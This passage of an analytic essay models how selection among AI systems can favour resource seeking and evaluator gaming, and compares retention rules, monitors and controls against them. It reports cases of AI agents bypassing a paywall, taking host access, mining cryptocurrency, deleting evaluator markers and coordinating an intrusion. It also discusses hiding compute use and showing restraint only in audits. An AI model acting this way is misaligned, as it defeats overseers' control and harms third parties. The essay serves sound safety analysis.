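| Claude | Data behind a paywall | It was useful for the task |
| o1 | Access to the host machine | Yes, because the target was not running |
| AI Scientist | More running time | Perhaps not, if faster code would have been enough |
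| ROME | Processor time for mining | No |

Whether an AI system had permission to take a resource is a separate question from whether its task required it. Claude bypassed the paywall without permission, which is a serious failure of control, but the data was relevant to its project. ROME's cryptocurrency mining is the clearest case of taking more than the task needs, since it had nothing to do with its training tasks. But a single incident cannot establish that a system is disposed to seek resources, because a disposition persists across situations.

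Repeated tests could show whether an agent takes extra compute only to finish its work or has a disposition to seek resources. If an agent takes extra compute in eight out of ten tasks when its allotment is too small, and in none out of ten when its allotment is ample, it is taking compute to finish its work. If it still takes extra in six of the ten tasks with an ample allotment, it has a disposition to seek resources, at least for tasks of that kind.

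Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself, and found it ineffective at both. Such tests typically give a model the goal of obtaining resources, so the results do not show whether it would try to obtain them without being told to. Even a model that would try may fail the test because it lacks the skill.

Even if an AI system is shown to be disposed to acquire resources, selection might not be the cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists competition and human data as separate sources of undesirable dispositions, and Masumori and Ikegami attributed the behavior of their energy-seeking agents to human data.

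The four cases would also have affected fitness differently. A longer time limit could have improved the AI Scientist's results, so a developer who looked only at those results might have favored that system. The Alibaba agent's mining used processors that the company needed for training and drew the attention of its security staff, which would probably count against the agent. But each case involves a single system, so none shows whether developers tend to keep the candidates that seek more resources.

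### Why company evidence is hard to interpret

Commercial models have gone through few generations. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. In the earlier example based on Harris's model, deceptive programs with a 30% advantage needed about 35 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. At five generations a year, that would take seven years. Selection inside a company can be faster, because OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately before combining them into an update. But OpenAI publishes little about the adjustments it rejects.

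Several causes also act at once. The April 2025 update changed how the model used ratings, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time cannot reveal such an interaction. Because the changes were released together, nobody can calculate from OpenAI's account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. That would require comparing the updated model with, for example, a version that had the same new data and memory but not the new reward signal.

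Outsiders who see only released models may misjudge how fast models are changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders' error could be larger for a trait such as resource seeking, because companies may withhold a model because it has that trait.

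METR saw much more than the public, but Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't see most of the reasons for them. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

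METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing resources between making models more capable and making them safer. The result would have been especially useful here as a rough indication of how much effort the company puts into correcting unwanted traits while it selects for performance. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

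## Selection rules that could counteract resource seeking and evaluator gaming

A developer who corrects successors has to keep doing so for as long as selection favors the unwanted trait. Changing the retention rule alters the selection term itself, but every rule has drawbacks and can fail.

### Charges, gates and bars

We can compare several rules on one population, the four candidates K to N. They try to claim 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of a compute pool, and they score 30, 40, 60 and 70 on 100 tasks. If the developer allots the design budget in proportion to score and successors copy their parents exactly, the mean claim rises from 0.30 to 0.37 and the mean score from 50 to 55.

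Suppose the developer subtracts a fixed amount of fitness per unit of the compute pool claimed, then redistributes the total equally so that the overall budget stays the same. Without this penalty, fitness rises by 1.4 per unit claimed, so a penalty of 1.4 removes the selection term and the mean claim stays at 0.30. A penalty of 2 makes the term negative. The fitness values become 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and the mean claim falls to 0.27.

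The charge applies only to the use that the developer measures. If the meters record half of every claim, a charge of 2 works like a charge of 1, and the mean claim rises to 0.32. With a charge, selection also favors concealment. A version of N that hides half its claim is charged 0.6 instead of 1.2, so its fitness is 1.4, compared with 0.8 for an N that hides nothing. The developer should therefore take the figures from the machines that supply the compute, not from the agents' own reports.

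A safety gate removes candidates that fail a check, whatever their score. If the gate always catches N, the candidate that claims the most resources, the mean claim falls to about 0.25. If it catches N half the time, the mean rises to about 0.32. The gate has to catch N two times in three to stop the rise.

A gate that blocks every copy of N does not change how strongly selection favors larger claims among K, L and M. If those three keep their fitness values, the mean claim rises from 0.25 to 0.29 in the second round and 0.32 in the third, and eventually approaches 0.40, the largest claim the gate allows. An imperfect gate also becomes less effective if successors inherit the traits that let their parents through. Suppose the gate misses half of N's copies because they hide their claims. All of N's remaining successors then hide theirs too, and the mean reaches 0.38 in the second round. It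 would reach 0.34 if the misses were random.

Harsher penalties do not always help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* gives an example in which faking helpfulness reduces an instance's yield by 15%, and only a moderate penalty favors genuine helpers. If faking reduced the yield by 11% instead, no penalty would work, because any penalty large enough to discourage open selfishness would make faking the best strategy.

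The developer could also set a bar and give the same budget to every candidate that clears it. If all four pass, selection stops and the mean claim stays at 0.30. If only the top three pass, the mean rises to 0.40, which is worse than proportional allotment does in the first round. But the three survivors have equal fitness, so the mean stays at 0.40, whereas proportional allotment raises it to 0.43 in the second round and higher after that. A bar is therefore most useful when it is low enough for modest candidates to pass and the developer doesn't keep raising it.

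| Retention rule | Mean claim after one round | Mean score after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to score | 0.37 | 55 |
| Charge of 1.4 | 0.30 | 50 |
| Charge of 2 | 0.27 | 48 |
| Gate that always catches N | 0.25 | 47 |
| Gate that catches N half the time | 0.32 | 52 |
| Bar that all four pass | 0.30 | 50 |
| Bar that the top three pass | 0.40 | 57 |

Claims and scores move together in every row because they are almost perfectly correlated in this population, so no retention rule can change one without changing the other. Suppose the designers add a fifth candidate that scores 70 and claims only 0.2. A charge of 2 then lowers the mean claim from 0.28 to 0.24, while the mean score stays at about 54. Charging works best when designers also produce candidates that score well and claim little.

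### Objective tests and human judgment

None of these rules stops a candidate from gaming the score. Harris describes two ways people could set fitness. They could give AI systems ordinary computational tasks and allot compute by measured performance. Or they could use their own judgment, for example by talking with the systems, testing the successors they produce or trying to gauge their alignment. The second method favors systems that appear useful, whether or not they are. Harris provisionally recommends objective criteria with a maximum score, because a program gains nothing by misleading people who have no say in the result.

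Harris concedes that such criteria would not eliminate reward hacking. The agent that deleted its evaluator's markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments earned a perfect score from an automated test. Brennan and colleagues describe a larger case, a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which an objective measure of success did not keep agents on the intended route. Roughly 1,200 agents were each judged only by whether they captured a "flag" from a target program, and the intended route was closed for 30 to 40% of the targets. The agents found a software registry that they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.

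Harris's argument still holds for the narrower problem of deceiving people. Developers can often fix a flawed test once they find out how it is being exploited, whereas a system that has become good at misleading evaluators may also mislead whoever supervises it later. But people can notice things that no test measures, as OpenAI's expert testers did before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A developer could use both by ranking candidates with automated tests and giving people only the power to reject. A candidate would then gain no extra budget by pleasing a reviewer, though it could still avoid rejection by deceiving one.

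Systems cannot game a test that covers every possible case. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, built a program-repair task in which the checker runs each proposed program on every possible combination of inputs. With eight inputs, a blind search needed an average of 1,094 calls to the checker, and a search that learned from its errors needed about 10. Both could solve the same 2,187 tasks, and neither could get a wrong program accepted. Under these conditions, stronger search pressure does no harm. But each extra input doubles the number of cases, from 256 with eight inputs to more than a million with twenty, and most tasks that people care about have no complete list of cases.

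### Independent and changing evaluators

When a complete test is impossible, several imperfect evaluators can do better than one. Suppose two reviewers each catch N 45% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them catches it 70% of the time, which is enough to stop the mean claim from rising. If they are copies of one model and always agree, they catch it only 45% of the time.

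Lu proves the general version for majority votes. If each check of the same answer is wrong at most a third of the time, the majority of *N* independent checks has at most an e^(−*N*/18) chance of being wrong, so 83 checks bring the error below 1%. The theorem does not cover correlated judges, so agreement among many copies of one model is weak evidence, particularly when the candidate belongs to the same family. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of good candidates and any one of them can veto, the developer loses 14% of the good candidates.

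Developers might hope to use AI reviewers to select research that will make later systems safer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability with *TASTE*, in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time (about 55 pairs), compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% (46 pairs) for guessing. Newer models have not obviously done better. In a rerun from November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang found that two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

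A judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, caught 5.4% of the low-soundness proposals. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Both rates are below the two-in-three rate that the gate against N requires, though catching a greedy agent may be easier than judging a research plan.

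Developers can also defend against gaming by changing the test between rounds. In the earlier coding example, candidate C beat B only because of a trick. If the developer picks one of five tests at random each round and the trick works on only one of them, C beats B in one round out of five on average. Changing the test helps much less against a general strategy, such as detecting whether any test is under way.

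Repeated selection also needs a limit on the total risk of error. If a developer tests 20 proposed successors that are no better than the current system, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Lu recommends setting an error budget for the whole run. For example, a 5% budget split evenly across the 20 tests would allow each a 0.25% chance of error. Lu also calls for fresh evaluations that compare each successor directly with its predecessor, and for an allowance for differences between the evaluation and real use. Stricter tests slow selection because they need more tasks to detect the same improvement.

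### Rewarding conduct as well as task success

A retention rule can also depend on how a system did its task. In the 80-to-20 example from Brennan and colleagues, the two actions are completing a task, which the environment usually rewards, and following a rule of conduct, such as staying within a compute allotment. Only copies that chose the rewarded action leave successors.

Suppose that each rewarded copy leaves two copies in the next generation. A lineage that always completes the task doubles every generation until conduct is first rewarded, on average in the fifth generation, and then disappears. A lineage that divides its copies 95 to 5 between task and conduct grows by about 5% per generation in the long run. With the 80 to 20 division, it grows by about 21%.

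This result offers limited reassurance, because copies in the fastest-growing lineage still break the rule 80% of the time. In general, that lineage follows a rule in each situation as often as the environment rewards following it there. If agents can tell an audit from ordinary work, and developers reward restraint only in audits, selection in the model favors agents that show restraint only in audits. To select for consistent restraint, developers must never reward violations where the rule applies.

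The 80 to 20 split also depends on all copies sharing the same outcome. If users judged each copy separately, always completing the task would give the fastest growth. If the whole lineage shares one outcome in only half of the generations, growth is fastest when 88% of copies complete the task. Holding a whole model line responsible for misconduct therefore selects for good conduct more strongly than dropping individual agents does.

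Brennan and colleagues show that when misconduct is penalized with fixed weights, as many developers would do, a valuable enough task outweighs any finite penalty. They fitted the best possible weights to a simulated environment of 144 situations. Where conduct had a value of 2.5 and people never approved of a violation, the agent still broke the rule more than half the time once the task was worth more than 3.4.

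They favor a policy that learns from experience how often people reward each action in each situation. But later training can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent has met a situation many times and people have always rewarded its conduct there, and the developer then trains it in a *sandbox*, a test environment that rewards only task completion.

| Earlier experiences that rewarded conduct | Task-only experiences until half the copies break the rule | Task-only experiences until a monitor has probably seen a violation |
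|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, with fading memory | At most 7 | At most 5 |

The third column assumes that the monitor checks one copy each time. The last row describes an agent that moves a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, so older experiences gradually lose influence. With a hundred times as much earlier experience, a complete reversal takes a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes less than ten times as long. If 100 copies run at once and the monitor checks them all, an agent with 1,000 earlier experiences will probably break the rule by the fourth task-only experience.

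Small neural networks behaved similarly. Those that kept retraining on their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only experiences per situation, while those that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on a language model, although Brennan and colleagues have proposed one. Their model also assumes that agents cannot deceive whoever hands out the rewards, so it offers no protection against gaming the conduct score.

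### Learned rules and fixed prohibitions

An agent that learns a rule never completely stops breaking it. In the same model, an agent that starts with no strong expectation breaks a rule an average of 4.5 times in 139 encounters, even if people never approve of a violation. Giving it the equivalent of 10,000 earlier lessons reduces the average to 0.014, and only a fixed prohibition reduces it to zero.

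However, if the prohibition is a mistake, the agent cannot discover this. Suppose people want the forbidden action 5% of the time. A lineage that never takes it disappears after 20 encounters on average, because copies that choose the unrewarded action leave no successors. Real developers are more forgiving, and Brennan and colleagues show that always following the rule can be the best strategy even when people occasionally want an exception, if an agent that refuses a rewarded task keeps some of its copies.

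The type of rule used against resource seeking could depend on how confident the developer can be that a behavior is wrong. Breaking into another organization's servers is a good candidate for a prohibition. Using more compute than planned on a hard problem is sometimes right, so a learned rule or a penalty for the extra compute suits it better.

A written instruction prohibits a behavior only if the agent never violates it, so permissions enforced by software are stronger. In the program-repair experiment, the software around the agent let it edit either four or all seven parts of a program with eight inputs. With four parts editable, it could solve 81 of the tasks, and Lu proves that no search strategy could solve certain others without the wider permission. Selection can't favor a behavior that no candidate can perform. However, the proof assumes that the software enforces the permissions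 correctly, and real environments can contain routes their builders overlooked, such as the registry in the OpenAI evaluation.

### Team scores and limits on inheritance

Scoring whole teams changes the between-group part of the selection term, and Muir's hens show how large the benefit can be when individuals succeed by harming their neighbors. The result depends on how the teams are formed. If the developer pairs K with N and L with M and gives both members of a pair their average fitness, each pair averages 1.0 and the mean claim stays at 0.30. Pairing K with L and M with N instead raises the mean claim to 0.36. Team scores also make it harder to tell which member did the useful work, and they do not discourage a team from taking resources from outsiders.

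Limits on inheritance offset the selection term through the transmission term, without changing the selection term itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose treating model variants as genetic material (abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*). Rana and Singh make this more specific. They want developers of high-impact agents to record every prompt, memory, tool library, model merge and reward model that passes from one system to another. Each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke. They would also forbid the release of agents that can acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

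A developer could go further and reset memories and configuration files in each generation. If successors then inherited only a fifth of their parents' difference from the average, the mean claim among K to N would rise by 0.014 instead of 0.07. But if the same files store useful skills, the gain in mean score would shrink from five points to one. A reset also would not remove traits stored in the model's parameters, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that such traits can survive when developers filter the training data.

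### Central control, staged reviews and waiting periods

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry put the most emphasis on controlling how AI systems reproduce. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that humans keep "absolute and complete" centralized control of reproduction, because any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it. *Robot Evolution* describes a similar plan for machines that build other machines. Robots would reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit how many it makes per day, test them before release and shut the process down.

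A factory is much easier to guard than software, which anyone with a copy and a server can reproduce. But control doesn't have to be perfect to prevent a takeover. An escaped program that would otherwise double every month dies out if defenders remove more than half of its copies each month, as long as the survivors are no harder to find than the copies already removed. Control would have to be perfect only if evasion improved faster than detection, as Müller and colleagues fear.

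Putting a central authority in charge of the retention rule does not by itself change what the rule rewards. An authority that kept the highest scorers would still select for large claims among K to N. Its mistakes would also affect every system at once, whereas separate developers might make different ones.

The benefits can also end when the control is removed. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* considers a case in which people use restrictions to make helpful systems common, then lift the restrictions. If nothing else rewards helping and it reduces a system's growth by 5%, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its former value within 50 AI generations. Rewards for helpfulness therefore have to be in place before the restrictions end.

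Some companies are adopting partial versions of these controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The staged reviews matter because rare failures take many trials to appear. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, while 30,000 tasks during staff use have a 95% chance. Staged review therefore partly answers Müller and colleagues' objection that evaluators will miss rare catastrophes, but only if someone recognizes the failure and the first one is not catastrophic.

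In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If a company completes a generation every 120 days, a full stop of 75 days between generations would reduce its pace from about three a year to fewer than two. The real delay would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working.

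A waiting period reduces the number of rounds per year and gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successors. It doesn't by itself change the selection term in any one round. If the extra time raised the chance of catching N from one half to three quarters, the mean claim would fall to about 0.29 instead of rising to 0.32. If the developer used the time only to prepare a larger training run, the wait would only postpone the same result.

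### The cost of acting alone

A rule that works inside one company can still fail across an industry. Suppose two equally large companies start with the same four candidates and grow in proportion to their mean scores. The first subtracts 2 points per unit of compute when selecting, and ends the round with a mean claim of 0.27 and a mean score of 48. The second selects on score alone and ends with a mean claim of 0.37 and a mean score of 55. The first company's share of all systems falls from 50% to about 47%, and the average claim across both companies rises to 0.32. If the gap in scores persisted, the first company would have about a fifth of the market after ten rounds.

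| Rule | Term it changes | Cost of adopting it alone | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for compute | Selection | Lower scores where extra compute helps | Systems use compute that nobody measures |
| Safety gate | Selection | Loss of some top scorers | Evasion, or claims just below the limit |
| Equal retention above a bar | Selection | Slower improvement | A high bar excludes modest candidates |
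| Objective or complete tests | Selection for gaming | Building and running the tests | Gaps in what the tests cover |
| Independent, changing evaluators | Selection for gaming | More reviews and false alarms | Shared blind spots |
| Rewards for conduct | Selection and transmission | Some unfinished tasks | Later training rewards only the task |
| Team scores | Selection between groups | Less precise credit for good work | Teams take from outsiders |
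| Limits on inheritance | Transmission | Loss of useful skills | Traits pass through parameters or data |
| Central control of reproduction | Depends on the rule that the controller applies | One company cannot impose it on others | Copies escape |
| Reviews and waiting periods | Mainly transmission, through more time for corrections | Delay | Rare or hidden failures |

A company that stops its systems from gaming tests gets products that work better, so it has a reason to invest in good evaluators whatever its rivals do. It likewise has a reason to limit excess compute that it pays for itself. It gains much less from restraining systems whose extra resources improve its products at someone else's expense, or from waiting while a competitor does not. Buyers could reward such restraint if they could observe it, but the economic models of self-copying machines suggest that buyers would tolerate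 small deviations from it.

Amodei proposes legislation that would require the wait and outside testing for all frontier developers and let the government block risky training. A common rule would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting relative to other covered companies, but not relative to developers in other countries. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The risk of capture would be greater for rules only the largest companies could afford to follow, such as long reviews by many independent evaluators, than for a requirement to measure and report how much compute each system takes.
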